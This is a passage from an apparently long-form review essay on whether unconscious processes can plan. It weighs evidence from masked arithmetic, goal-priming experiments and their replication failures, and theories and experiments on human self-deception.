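In the main arithmetic experiment, people were shown a hidden problem such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" without the answer. They then saw a visible number and said it aloud as fast as they could. They were slightly faster when the number was the answer, which is 2 in this example. To produce this effect by calculation, the brain would have to work out 9 − 3 and then subtract 4, which is the sort of chain that failed with masked digits. The effect appeared for subtraction problems but not for addition problems such as "3 + 1 + 4 =".

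That pattern is odd, since most people find addition easier. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data and found several other problems:

- The evidence for any effect became weak once they allowed for the fact that some target numbers are quicker to say than others.
- The data didn't support the claim that subtraction and addition differed. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in another without the difference between them being significant.
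- When a number primes another, the effect normally gets smaller as the numbers get further apart, so an unconscious 2 should help a little with saying 3. They found no such pattern.
- Reaction times on individual trials gave no clue as to whether the visible number was the right answer, as they should have if people had really solved the problem each time.

Selecting participants creates another difficulty. Researchers usually test afterwards whether people could see the hidden material, and exclude those who do better than chance. But someone who can identify the material 60% of the time will still get half or fewer right about one time in six on a 32-question test. Some of the people who remain in the analysis will therefore have seen something. David Shanks pointed out in 2017 that this can make the effects of conscious perception look unconscious. Hassin's result might still be right,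 but it is poor evidence for chaining, given its small effect, odd pattern and failed replications.

Also in 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported an even more ambitious finding, that people could follow an unseen instruction to add and apply it to a pair of unseen digits that came afterwards. This would involve switching tasks, holding on to an instruction and doing arithmetic, all without awareness. A careful replication in 2024 found no evidence for the effect.

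### The "Yes It Can" debate

Hassin's *Yes It Can* (2013) argues for the much more general claim that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can, including pursuing goals, exercising control and reasoning. The idea has some appeal because consciousness handles very little at a time, so a mind that needed it for everything difficult would often get stuck.

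Hesselmann and Moors replied in *Definitely Maybe* (2015) that Hassin had described the literature too favourably. They thought social psychologists report stronger unconscious effects than cognitive psychologists largely because the two fields define and measure awareness differently, and they argued that the experimental method Hassin favoured couldn't establish such a general claim. In a later response, Hassin's side accepted many of the points about selectiveness but said that much of the evidence he had left out supported him.

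If chaining is itself a fundamental function, Hassin's thesis requires unconscious chains of reasoning, and the best-known evidence for them has held up badly. But if adding and comparing are fundamental and chaining is just a way of arranging them, the thesis can be true even if unconscious processes never plan anything.

The word "can" also makes the thesis hard to refute, because failure in one experiment never shows that unconscious processes couldn't succeed in another. A more useful question is how well they perform a particular function, and how quickly performance declines as the number of steps grows. In the evidence so far, performance is at or near chance by two new steps.

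### Bridging a gap in time

A chain can break because its first result disappears before the second step begins. The evidence that learning across a gap requires awareness, cited earlier as some indirect support for the serial view, comes largely from work by Robert Clark and Larry Squire. In 1998 they played sounds to people who were watching a silent film. One sound predicted a puff of air to the eye and another didn't. People who could later say what predicted the puff learned better than those who couldn't, but only when a silent gap separated the sound from the puff, a procedure called trace conditioning.

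People might have noticed the connection because they had already begun to blink. Clark and Squire controlled for this in a later experiment by distracting some people from the connection and telling others about it in advance. Awareness still made a difference when there was a gap between the stimuli.

In 2002, Peter Lovibond and Shanks argued that the evidence for learning without awareness is weak even when the sound and the puff overlap. If they are right, awareness matters for this kind of learning generally, not only when the learner has to hold the sound in mind across a gap.

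A result from sleeping people is harder to reconcile with the claim. Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012), again using trace conditioning, played tones to sleepers and followed them with pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones that had preceded pleasant smells, and they still did so after waking, unaware that they had learned anything. They may have been briefly conscious of the tones in their sleep. But some researchers already treat trace conditioning in unresponsive patients as a sign of consciousness, and if every success is interpreted that way, no result could count against the claim.

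Unseen information can also last for several seconds in people who are awake. Dehaene (2026), in *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*, describes experiments in which a dot flashed at one of 24 positions, followed by a mask. People who said they hadn't seen the dot could still guess its position better than chance up to four seconds later, even while remembering five digits. On these trials, their brains did not show the sustained change in rhythm that accompanies conscious memory. Dehaene thinks the position is stored as a temporary change in the strength of connections between neurons, which doesn't require the neurons to stay continuously active.

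So holding something in memory doesn't seem to require awareness, but working on it might. In a further experiment, a letter signaled that people should rotate the remembered position of a dot by 120 degrees before answering. They again did better than chance on trials where they hadn't seen the dot. But after the letter appeared, the brain rhythm typical of conscious effort showed up whether or not they had seen the dot, so the rotation may have been conscious even when the memory was not. Brain recordings also showed the remembered position moving to the rotated place in the same way on seen and unseen trials.

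Dehaene concludes that people consciously tried to retrieve the position and then consciously rotated it, since a dormant memory can't be manipulated. The recordings make this the better explanation, but the change in rhythm alone is less decisive than it seems, because anyone told to rotate a dot they never saw will presumably make a conscious effort, whatever part of the brain does the rotating.

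### Weak signals and strong ones

Masking tests one fairly weak kind of hidden processing. Slides from the Collège de France (2009) list several ways information can stay out of consciousness. Neurons fire only briefly in response to a masked stimulus. Other information is stored in systems with no connection to the cortex, such as those in the brain stem, or in the strength of connections between neurons, as knowledge of grammar is.

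A failure to chain masked digits shows that a brief, weak stimulus can't drive two newly combined operations, or drives them too poorly for anyone to detect. A background process for finding coffee would have a goal that came from a strong, familiar desire, as well as years of knowledge about cafés, and the broken coffee machine would be clearly visible. There is no reason for its information to fade within half a second.

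Strong signals get a lot of processing without attention or consciousness. In recordings made during brain surgery, which Dehaene discusses, neurons in patients under general anaesthesia responded to the meanings of words in a story, and their firing carried information about the previous and next words. The researchers took this to mean that the unconscious brain was predicting upcoming words, but Dehaene points out that neighbouring words are so closely related that one can often be inferred from another. Even if the brain was predicting words, that is very different from choosing what to do about them.

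The queue for decisions offers a better test than the masked digits, because the stimulus that waits is clearly visible. If the brain could carry out a step during the wait, that step should add nothing to the total time. In the table, the second task waits 300 milliseconds when there is no gap between the two. Ruthruff, Jeff Miller and Thomas Lachmann used this logic in 1995 to test whether people can mentally rotate a letter while they are still deciding about something else. For the most part they couldn't, which supports the serial view more strongly than the masked digits do.

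This test still covers only a few hundred milliseconds and a task people had just been given. Neither it nor the masking experiments would detect a process that returned to a familiar problem over several days, using whatever capacity was free. Incubation studies cover longer periods, but so far they have found little that active memories and forgetting can't explain.

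## Goals set off by cues people do not notice

In the experiments on incubation and chained sums, people knew their goal because an experimenter had told them. The American psychologist John Bargh proposed in 1990 that familiar situations also activate goals constantly, and that people then pursue these goals without having chosen them or knowing that they are doing so. If he is right, some goals never pass through the workspace. Defenders of the background view would still need to show that these goals involve planning.

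### How a situation could activate a goal

Bargh calls his proposal the auto-motive model. Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, explain it roughly as follows:

1. People store goals in memory in much the same way as other concepts, such as stereotypes or the idea of honesty.
2. When two things are repeatedly active in memory at the same time, an association forms between them. A woman who always competes with her brother comes to associate him with competing.
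3. Once the association is strong enough, the situation activates the goal. Her brother walks in, and the goal of competing becomes active without any decision to compete.
4. The goal then affects her thoughts and behaviour just as it would if she had chosen it.

Anyone who holds the serial view should be able to accept the first three steps, since that view already explains a good deal by association. The fourth step is a bolder claim, because her brother's arrival might only make her think about competing, or feel tense, without giving her a goal.

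Gráinne Fitzsimons and Bargh tested the model by reminding students of their mothers. The reminder improved scores on a verbal test for students who usually tried to make their mothers proud, but not for students who had other goals with their mothers, such as friendship. Students who wanted to make their mothers proud but got no reminder did no better than the comparison group. So the effect seemed to depend on each student's history and not just on the idea of a mother.

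Psychologists call such a reminder a prime. People can usually see the prime, for example as a word in a puzzle, but they don't suspect that it affects what they do next.

### How a goal differs from an idea

In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments meant to show that primes can activate real goals. The alternative is that reading words such as *win* and *succeed* might make someone think about success without making them want it.

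In the first experiment, people solved a word-search puzzle that contained either words about achievement or neutral words such as *carpet*. They then had ten minutes to find 30 hidden words in three more puzzles. The achievement group found 26 on average, and the neutral group found 21.5. In the second experiment, words about cooperation made people more cooperative in a negotiation game, as did an explicit instruction to cooperate.

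These results alone can't separate a goal from an idea, because an active idea of achievement might also affect behaviour. The other three experiments therefore tested for signs of motivation that psychologists had identified decades earlier. Kurt Lewin thought that people who want something keep trying despite difficulty and resume after an interruption. An unused idea soon fades, but according to John Atkinson and David Birch, a motive stays active, or even gets stronger, until the person reaches the goal or gives it up.

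The third experiment used this difference in timing. After reading the same achievement words, people either judged how ambitious a character in a story was or searched for words, starting immediately or after five minutes. With no delay, the prime made the character seem more ambitious and helped people find words. After the delay, the effect on judgements had disappeared, but the effect on finding words had more than doubled. This is the neatest of the results because a single cause seems to have produced two effects that changed in opposite directions.

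The fourth experiment tested persistence. While people were making words from Scrabble tiles, the experimenter told them over an intercom to stop, and a hidden camera recorded whether they did. More than half of those who had read achievement words kept going, compared with just over a fifth of the others.

In the fifth experiment, a staged breakdown interrupted a word search. Five minutes later, the experimenter said there was only time to finish it or to rate some cartoons, the task most people would normally have preferred. Of the people who had read achievement words, 66% went back to the word search, compared with 35% of the others.

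Gollwitzer and Bargh describe another sign of a goal, which is that it weakens once a person has satisfied it. People who had read words about competition expected their opponent in a game to be competitive too, but this expectation disappeared if they first had a chance to compete at something else. Using an idea should make it more active, so the disappearance suggests that the words had set off a goal and not just an idea.

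None of these marks is evidence of planning, though. When the signal came, the people with the Scrabble tiles only had to keep doing what they were already doing, as the digger wasp does, and didn't have to find a new way to reach their goal.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Bargh's best-known experiment, from 1996, tested a stereotype, not a goal. People who had read words associated with old age, such as *Florida* and *bingo*, walked about 11% more slowly when leaving the laboratory. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with automatic timing and found no difference. They then led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others fast. People who had read the words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters had probably influenced them unintentionally, and other priming experiments could have the same flaw.

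Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the first achievement experiment in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013). Each student drew a folded, taped puzzle from a box, so the experimenter didn't know whether it contained achievement words. The 48 students who read achievement words found 17.8 words on average, and the other 50 found 19.4, the opposite of the original pattern. When they added the five-minute delay, with 66 students, both groups averaged 19.3 words.

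If the effect were as large as in Bargh's first experiment, about 0.70 standard deviations, these two studies would have had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting it, and about a 1.4% chance of both missing it. But either study would probably have missed an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against a small one.

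Another, simpler problem with the original experiment may be that it used only one puzzle for each kind of word. If the achievement puzzle happened to contain more diagonal words, for example, it could have given people better practice for the next puzzles. Harris and colleagues avoided this by using five versions of each puzzle. Their experimenter waited outside the room, and Bargh suggested that the effect might need an experimenter present. Harris and colleagues pointed out that other researchers have reported goal priming over the internet.

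The reported effects of goal priming are also suspiciously large. Reading *doctor* makes people slightly faster at recognising *nurse*, and many laboratories have confirmed effects of this kind. In one such dataset, the effect was only about 0.06 standard deviations, whereas well-known goal-priming studies have reported effects of 0.5 to 1. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of study measure effects differently, but it would be odd if reading a word affected people's goals so much more than their recognition of the next word.

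Meta-analyses give more support to goal priming. In 2016, Evan Weingarten and colleagues estimated that words related to an action or goal change behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation, and they thought publication bias had inflated this estimate only slightly. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, put more weight on the analysis having found any such bias.

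Shanks and Vadillo mainly criticise another meta-analysis from 2021, by Chen and three colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.45 overall and 0.68 in workplaces. In one of the workplace studies, a photograph of a woman winning a race raised a fundraising call centre's takings by nearly 30%. Shanks and Vadillo point out that 0.68 is twice the average effect of goals that people set openly, which would mean that a photograph on a sheet of paper has more effect than a direct request to raise more money. Their own analysis of 13 workplace studies, with 683 people in total, found signs of publication bias and too few participants to give reliable results.

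*An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) added three laboratory studies and estimated an average effect of 0.44, nearly the same as the earlier estimate. That isn't very reassuring, since averaging biased studies gives a biased average however many there are.

Large replications are better evidence, because the researchers commit to a method in advance and journals are more likely to publish the result either way. One multi-laboratory project failed to reproduce the reported effect of money reminders on behaviour, and another failed to reproduce a well-known effect of words about hostility. In a review of money priming, 62% of ordinary studies found an effect, compared with only 11% of studies whose plans were registered in advance. These studies weren't about achievement goals, but one preregistered replication that did test them also failed.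 It closely followed a study by Baruch Eitam and colleagues in which achievement words had seemed to improve people's learning.

Harris and colleagues retested only one of the three marks of goal pursuit, growth with delay, and did not find it. They did not test persistence or resumption because the basic effect had not appeared. Other researchers have reported similar marks, but they used different goals and methods, so none of their studies directly replicated any of the marks. Harris and colleagues explain that such studies can't replace exact repetitions, because a loose variation gets published as support if it succeeds, but if it fails, people tend to blame the changes and forget about it.

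### A hidden goal or an unnoticed trigger

Some goal-priming effects may still be real, even if they are much smaller than the early experiments suggested. That would leave open what people are unaware of. Custers and Aarts (2010) argue in *The Unconscious Will* that people can pursue a goal without being aware that they are pursuing it. A more modest possibility is that people know what they are trying to do but not what prompted it.

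Gollwitzer and Bargh regard a result from the cooperation experiment as their strongest evidence that people can successfully pursue a goal without being aware of it. After the game, people rated how hard they had tried to cooperate. Among those who had been explicitly instructed to cooperate, the ratings matched how much they had cooperated. Among those who had only read words about cooperation, the correlation was close to zero.

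But the instruction also gave people a description of what they were doing. Someone who did not receive it might have tried to be fair, or to avoid annoying the other player, without thinking of this as trying to cooperate. Their rating would then be a poor guide to their behaviour, even though they were conscious of a goal throughout.

The achievement experiments are even harder to interpret as evidence of hidden goals, because the behaviour that was supposed to reveal an unconscious goal seems to have involved conscious decisions. Participants in the word search knew that they were looking for words. Those who kept arranging Scrabble tiles after the signal presumably knew that they were disobeying it, and those who gave up the cartoons did so by conscious choice. Reading *succeed* could make a person care slightly more about succeeding without contradicting the serial view.

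*Unconscious Motives and Actions* (Lumer, 2019) describes several ways this could happen. The words may put people in an energetic mood in which better ways of searching come to mind first. They may strengthen a desire to do well, or prompt a conscious goal. They may also make one option more noticeable, so that people choose it for reasons unconnected with achievement, as when someone returns to an unfinished puzzle because unfinished things annoy them. The group's average would then look like the pursuit of achievement even if few members were pursuing it.

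Lumer concludes that people in such experiments usually decide consciously and act intentionally, with a slight bias in how they weigh their options. But if the result of the walking experiment were real, he argues, people would be walking to the exit intentionally, but their slow pace would not be intentional, because their intention didn't specify a speed.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes, which make something happen at a particular time, from structuring causes, which explain why a trigger has the effect it does. Pressing a switch is the triggering cause of the hall light coming on. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why the switch controls the light and not the doorbell.

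People sometimes set up such links between a cue and a response themselves. Someone who wants to eat less meat can resolve to ask for a vegetarian dish when the waiter comes. Peter Gollwitzer calls such a resolution an implementation intention, and thinks the cue sets off the response almost automatically. Even if the person orders with hardly a thought, their earlier conscious decision was the structuring cause, so there is no reason to suspect a hidden agent.

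In most goal-priming experiments, only the trigger is clearly unconscious. The participants had agreed to do the task, and most of them presumably wanted to do reasonably well at it. In the experiment on mothers, the association depended on goals that students described when Fitzsimons and Bargh surveyed them. To show that a goal was hidden, an experimenter would need to find one that changed people's behavior even though they could not report it when asked directly. The habit of being curt with people who have a certain accent would be a better candidate, because the person never noticed or chose the association behind it.

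Lumer's account has gaps as well. He thinks people would notice and correct any serious distortion of their decisions, and he points out that most priming experiments offer options of roughly equal value. Priming plausibly works mainly when little is at stake, but such experiments can't show whether it also works when the stakes are higher. He also uses global workspace theory to explain why unconscious processes can't weigh many considerations at once. The serial view relies on the same theory, so his conclusion is not independent evidence for that view.

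Lumer does allow for some unconscious decisions. A teacher absorbed in a lecture may walk over and open a window, or someone in conversation may lean on a nearby chair. He thinks these situations are too unusual for a stored routine to explain the behaviour. In his view, an unconscious process must have found a suitable means to an end, although it considered only one option and one consequence.

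This would be a very simple planner, but teachers have also opened windows in stuffy rooms hundreds of times, so habit might explain the action. As with the closed road for the absent-minded driver, a better test would be whether a teacher whose window jammed opened the door instead while carrying on with the lecture.

### Explaining behaviour by an inner controller

People who believe in hidden goals can easily come to imagine a hidden person who has them. Wegner (2005), in *Who Is the Controller of Controlled Processes?*, argues that explaining behavior by an inner agent fails because that agent needs explaining too. Adding smaller and smaller agents inside it only postpones the explanation, and saying that it simply decides gives no way to predict what it will do.

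Wegner mainly criticises psychologists for leaving a conscious self in charge of whatever they can't explain as automatic, so his objection applies to the serial view's single planner as much as to a hidden subagent. Both sides can answer this objection by dividing the agent into simpler parts, as Dennett did, but they then have to say what those parts do. "Her competitive side took over" explains her behaviour only if someone says what this side represents and how it chooses between means. The auto-motive model doesn't need a competitive side because it explains her behaviour by an association between the brother and competing.

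Wegner also thinks that people infer that they have acted on purpose, and can be wrong. In one experiment, people moved a cursor with a mouse that they shared with the experimenter's accomplice, who sometimes secretly forced the cursor to stop on a picture, such as a swan. People tended to feel that they had stopped there intentionally if they heard the word *swan* one or five seconds before the stop, but not if they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

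People can also fail to recognise their own actions. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of someone who can't speak while that person appears to point at letters. Researchers asked the helper and the other person different questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions only the helper had heard. The helpers produced detailed, grammatical messages while believing that someone else was writing them.

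Composing a sentence is far more sophisticated than finding a few extra words in a puzzle, and it involves choosing words to reach an end. But the helpers had consciously heard the questions, and they may have consciously thought of the answers too. If so, they were wrong only about who was moving the hand. To find evidence of unconscious planning, researchers would need messages whose content the helper had never consciously considered.

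## Self-deception as evidence of hidden planning

The helpers in facilitated communication were wrong about who was writing, but there is no sign that any part of them was trying to keep them from finding out. In self-deception, the ignorance seems deliberate. Someone in debt may open all their post except the letters from the bank, and tell friends, apparently sincerely, that their finances are fine. People who believe that part of the mind schemes against the rest cite this kind of example most often.

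Their argument starts from the fact that the person leaves only the bank's letters unopened. A careless person would leave letters of every kind. For the person to skip only the bank's, something in them has to recognise those letters, know that they contain bad news, and steer the person's hand to the rest of the pile. The person can't know all this, because then they wouldn't have a false belief about their finances. So something else in them must know it and act on it.

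### The censor

In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Sigmund Freud proposed that a censor in the mind lets unacceptable wishes into dreams only in disguise, just as press censorship forces a political writer to hint at a criticism. In later lectures he pictured the unconscious as an entrance hall crowded with impulses, with a watchman at the door to a drawing room that stood for consciousness. As Lumer explains, Freud's unconscious is motivated, in that its contents stay hidden because the person rejects them. People in priming experiments, by contrast, have no reason to hide the prime from themselves.

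Jean-Paul Sartre objected in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that Freud's censor must know what it represses, because it has to tell shameful wishes from harmless ones. Sartre also pointed out that patients in psychoanalysis often resist when the analyst gets close to the truth, for example by refusing to talk. The conscious person can't be directing this resistance, because they don't know the truth. The repressed wish can't be directing it either, because Freud thought such wishes were trying to get out. That leaves the censor, which would have to know the truth and know that it was hiding it. Sartre concluded that Freud had only moved the self-deception from the person to the censor.

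Sartre's objection depends on his view that all consciousness is aware of itself, so a censor that knew about the wish would have to hide this knowledge from itself too. Without that assumption, the censor can know the truth while the person doesn't, which is no more contradictory than one person lying to another. But the censor is then a second mind with its own beliefs and purposes, and defenders of the background view have to show that such a mind exists rather than assume it.

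A censor might also know much less than Sartre assumed. A spam filter can block nearly every fake-lottery message by responding to certain words, without knowing what a lottery is. Someone's hand might similarly avoid an envelope because its logo has become unpleasant. The experiment with hidden nude images suggests that attention can respond to the content of something people don't know they have seen. Selectivity therefore requires something that detects the threat, but this detector needn't know why the threat matters or whom it is protecting.

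### Dividing the mind

In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) describes two puzzles that arise if deceiving yourself is like deceiving someone else. A liar knows the truth, so self-deceivers would have to believe both a claim and its opposite. A lie also tends to fail if the victim knows the liar's plan, and self-deceivers would always know their own.

Donald Davidson's 1982 solution was to divide the mind. In his example, you want your neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there, and the neighbour comes in to look at it. Your wish caused the visit, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for visiting. Davidson thought irrationality has the same structure within one person. The debtor's wish to be solvent causes the belief that they are solvent, although wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. He concluded that the wish and the belief must belong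 to different parts of the mind, each fairly consistent by itself.

Davidson said that these parts needn't be independent agents. He only needed a boundary across which one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. Two sets of beliefs that the person never compares would be enough.

David Pears went further in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). He thought a wish could form a subsystem with its own aim of getting the main system to hold a comforting belief without finding out how the belief arose. The subsystem could bias how the person interprets what they already know, control what new information they come across, or have them act as if something were true so that they come to believe it.

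The subsystem Pears proposes would be a real planner, because it would have to predict where unwelcome facts were likely to turn up and how the main system would react to them in order to control what the main system came across. But his view needs evidence that part of a person is this skilled at deception. It should also explain why a subsystem that knows the person is in debt would protect their mood rather than their bank balance.

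### Purposes without a planner

Mark Johnston argued in 1988 that self-deception is the work of a mental mechanism, with nobody doing the deceiving. When someone anxiously wants something to be true, the mechanism tends to make them believe it, which relieves the anxiety. Johnston called such mechanisms mental tropisms, after the way plants turn towards light. The mechanism is purposive because it exists to reduce anxiety. But like Searle's plant, it has a function and no goal, since nobody operates it and it doesn't work out how to reduce anxiety.

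A tropism can explain why people's false beliefs are often comforting. It is less clear how it explains the variety of ways in which people hold on to them, since a plant has only one way of turning towards the light. Mele fills this gap with ordinary biases in how people handle evidence. He describes four ways in which wanting something to be true can lead someone to believe it:

- They fail to see that a piece of evidence counts against it.
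- They take evidence against it as evidence for it.
- Their attention drifts away from unwelcome evidence and towards welcome evidence.
- They find obscure evidence for it while overlooking obvious evidence against it.

In one of Mele's examples, Sam has trusted his wife, Sally, for years. She has begun to come home late, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with another man. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so going out in public with the man suggests that she isn't having one. He asks her for an explanation and accepts it. The possibility that Sally is unfaithful is painful, so he drops it quickly, and innocent explanations come to mind more easily. This can happen without Sam first concluding that she is unfaithful. In Mele's view, Sam is deceiving himself if his belief that she is faithful is false, his evidence counts against it, and he holds it because his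 wishes biased how he treated that evidence.

Mele supports this account with an experiment Ziva Kunda published in 1987. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while among men the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. When the supposed danger was modest, the difference among the women disappeared. The women's doubts were as selective as the debtor's handling of the post, but they could have come from looking harder for flaws in a worrying article or from reading it less carefully. Neither explanation requires the women to have first accepted the article and then hidden this from themselves.

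William Talbott argued in 1995 that bias can't explain why people deceive themselves in one situation but not in another that is very similar. Mele discusses this with the example of Don, an academic who would like to believe that his article is ready to submit but spends another week looking for problems. After a journal rejects it, he convinces himself that the referees misunderstood him. His wish and his evidence might have been equally strong both times. On Talbott's view, the difference is that Don decided to deceive himself only after the rejection, without being aware of deciding. Mele replies that something must have led Don to decide this only the second time, and that it could have biased him directly, without any decision. For example, he may have dreaded submitting bad work, but he had less to lose by being wrong about the referees.

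Mele's reply works, because positing a hidden decision adds nothing unless it predicts something that the person's fear doesn't. His own explanation is rather flexible, though, since after the fact one can usually find some difference in what a person feared. It would be stronger if someone first measured people's fear of being wrong and then used it to predict who would deceive themselves.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, raise another problem. At a gathering that one of them attended, a doctoral student with little to show for six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry in his face. If bias had simply given her a false belief, she should have been able to enjoy it in peace. This is a good reason to think that self-deceivers often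 half know the truth. Mele can accept that, because he allows that people may suspect something while believing the opposite, and having a suspicion, even a painful one, falls far short of having a hidden plan to suppress it.

### Cheating on a medical test

Quattrone and Tversky (1984) reported the best-known experiment on self-deception in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. They asked 38 students to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, that one type means a shorter life, and that exercise reveals which type someone has by changing their tolerance of cold. They told some students that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it less well. After a minute of hard exercise, all the students put an arm back in the water.

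Most students changed their times in the direction that meant good news. They kept their arm in longer if they thought healthy people could, and took it out sooner if they thought the opposite. This could not affect their hearts, so they were cheating on their own diagnosis. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), only nine of the 38 admitted trying to change their time, while 29 denied it. About 60% of those who denied it thought they had a healthy heart, compared with 20% (only about two people) of those who admitted it.

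Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried, and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele thinks the unconscious belief is unnecessary. The students wanted a healthy heart and believed a certain change would be a sign of one. That desire and belief could lead them to produce the change without believing, consciously or not, that they were doing so on purpose.

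There is better evidence that a person can register something and deny it at the same time. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a patient who ignored the left side of his visual field after a stroke. Asked whether a target was present, he denied seeing targets on the left as quickly as he detected targets on the right. When there was no target anywhere, he searched for much longer before saying so. Some part of him must have detected the targets on the left. The researchers think he realised there was no point in looking elsewhere. But finding a target normally ends a search, so his search could have stopped without further reasoning, and the damage could have kept the result from reaching the processes that produce speech.

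Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also think that Mele's explanation of the cold-water experiment attributes too much to motivation. They think whatever changed the students' times must have represented both their natural tolerance and the faked one. This doesn't seem right. Hungry people buy more at the supermarket without anything in them working out what they would have bought after lunch. If a student takes each extra second in the water as good news, that second becomes a little easier to bear, and the arm stays in longer without anything needing to represent when it would otherwise have come out.

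Their own model makes it possible to put numbers on this. It gives the total value of keeping an arm in the water for $x$ seconds as

$$V(x) = u(x) + \lambda \sum_\theta v(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid x).$$

Here $u(x)$ is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, and $\theta$ is a trait that people can't observe directly, such as their type of heart. $v(\theta)$ is how good it would feel to learn that one has it, $p(\theta \mid x)$ is how likely the trait seems after $x$ seconds, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to such news.

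Suppose staying in for 40 seconds instead of 30 causes a student 3 more units of discomfort. Let a good heart be worth 10 units and a bad one nothing, with $\lambda$ equal to 1. If the longer time raises the apparent chance of a good heart from 0.5 to 0.9, the news is worth 4 units more, and the student stays in. But Prelec and Bodner (2003) point out in *Self-signaling and self-control* that people who know they are acting to get good news should discount it. If this student knows they are doing so, the longer time might raise the apparent chance only to 0.6. The news is then worth 1 unit more, which doesn't make up for the discomfort.

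People therefore benefit from denying the effort, but the denial need not be a planned cover-up. Amos Tversky compared self-deception to a cover-up, according to a Stanford University News Service release, but he meant a failure to pass on information, as when an accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know. The model similarly needs one process that selects actions and another that draws conclusions from them without access to all the motives behind them. It doesn't require either process to plan to mislead the other.

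Habit can't explain why the students' behaviour reversed when Quattrone and Tversky reversed the link they had made up between cold and heart disease, since the students had only just heard of it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, in which an agent changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects, and the students passed on their first attempt. But they had heard about the link consciously and could see at once which result would be good news. Conscious thought could therefore explain everything except why 29 of them didn't admit to trying, and some of those may have been embarrassed, or have tried for a moment and then forgotten.

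Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found a similar mismatch when women could get good news about the future of their skin by changing how much pain they tolerated. The women changed their tolerance, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure how much of such a response is chosen and how much is involuntary, and they resolve the uncertainty in whichever way suits them. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that this kind of self-deception requires a situation vague enough to allow either interpretation, and tested the idea with a dot-tracking task. If they are right, this counts against a resourceful hidden planner, which could presumably create vagueness where there was none.

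### Learned rewards and separate voters

Learned associations can also produce evasions that look planned. Suppose someone is deciding whether to post a comment in an online argument. When they imagine a forceful version, the predicted reward might be +4 for making the point and −6 for the angry replies, for a total of −2. A softer version might get +3 and −2, for a total of +1, so they start rewording the comment.

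They could also close the page. That makes no point and attracts no replies, but it ends an uncomfortable deliberation, and the brain can learn from the relief. In a standard model of learning, each outcome moves a prediction part of the way towards what actually happened:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

$V$ is the predicted reward, $r$ is the reward the person gets, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. If the relief is worth 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the predicted reward for closing the page rises from 0 to 1 after the first time, to 1.5 after the second and to 1.75 after the third. From the second time on, closing the page has a higher predicted reward than posting even the softer comment.

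This person now reliably avoids criticism, and may sincerely say that the argument wasn't worth their time. Nothing in the model represents pride or a plan to protect it, even though a friend might suspect that part of the person is protecting their pride.

Some people who notice such conflicts in themselves reply that their drives feel like separate voters, and that any single reward signal is just the sum of the votes. *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, another post in Sotala's series, suggests that such voters, or subagents, compete to put thoughts and feelings into consciousness, and that people often take them as plain fact. For example, a frightened subagent might produce the thought "This argument is a waste of time", which the person mistakes for an observation.

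The arithmetic is the same whether drives are treated as voters or as numbers in a sum, but only a voter can vote tactically. Supporters of a small party sometimes vote for their second choice because their first has no chance of winning. If drives did this, the fear of criticism might push for one more check of the sources when the wish to post was too strong to defeat directly, and stop pushing once that wish had faded. Evidence of tactics would have to show that one drive's effect on another changes in ways that further the first drive's goal. An effect alone wouldn't be enough, because thirst can make food less appealing without any tactics.

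When someone on a budget orders a pizza in a hurry, the hurry looks tactical because it keeps the thought of money away. This raises a small version of Sartre's puzzle, since something in the person must already have noticed the cost in order to avoid thinking about it. But a twinge of discomfort may be enough to explain the avoidance. The thought of money begins to form and feels bad, so the person turns back to the thought of pizza, which feels good. In the past, ordering slowly has also given them time to reconsider, and they have sometimes decided against the pizza. Learning from these outcomes would then favour ordering quickly, even if nothing in the person represented why speed helps.

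The best-known version of the story is also weak evidence of a hidden planner because the person telling it was aware of being tempted to order quickly to avoid noticing the cost. Others may do the same thing and forget. *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* describes how its author checked during walks what had just been on his mind, and found that he normally forgot about 95% of his thoughts by the time he got home. This is one person's estimate, but it makes a brief, forgotten conscious scheme a serious alternative to an unconscious one.

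### Evasions that nobody has practised

One could distinguish a planner from a learned habit by changing the situation so that the old way of avoiding information now reveals it. Suppose the pizza app is redesigned so that going straight to the checkout shows the price in large type, while a slower route through past orders never shows it. Someone with a habit of hurrying will see the price. A process that is trying to keep the price out of mind, and has information about the new design, should take the slower route the first time.

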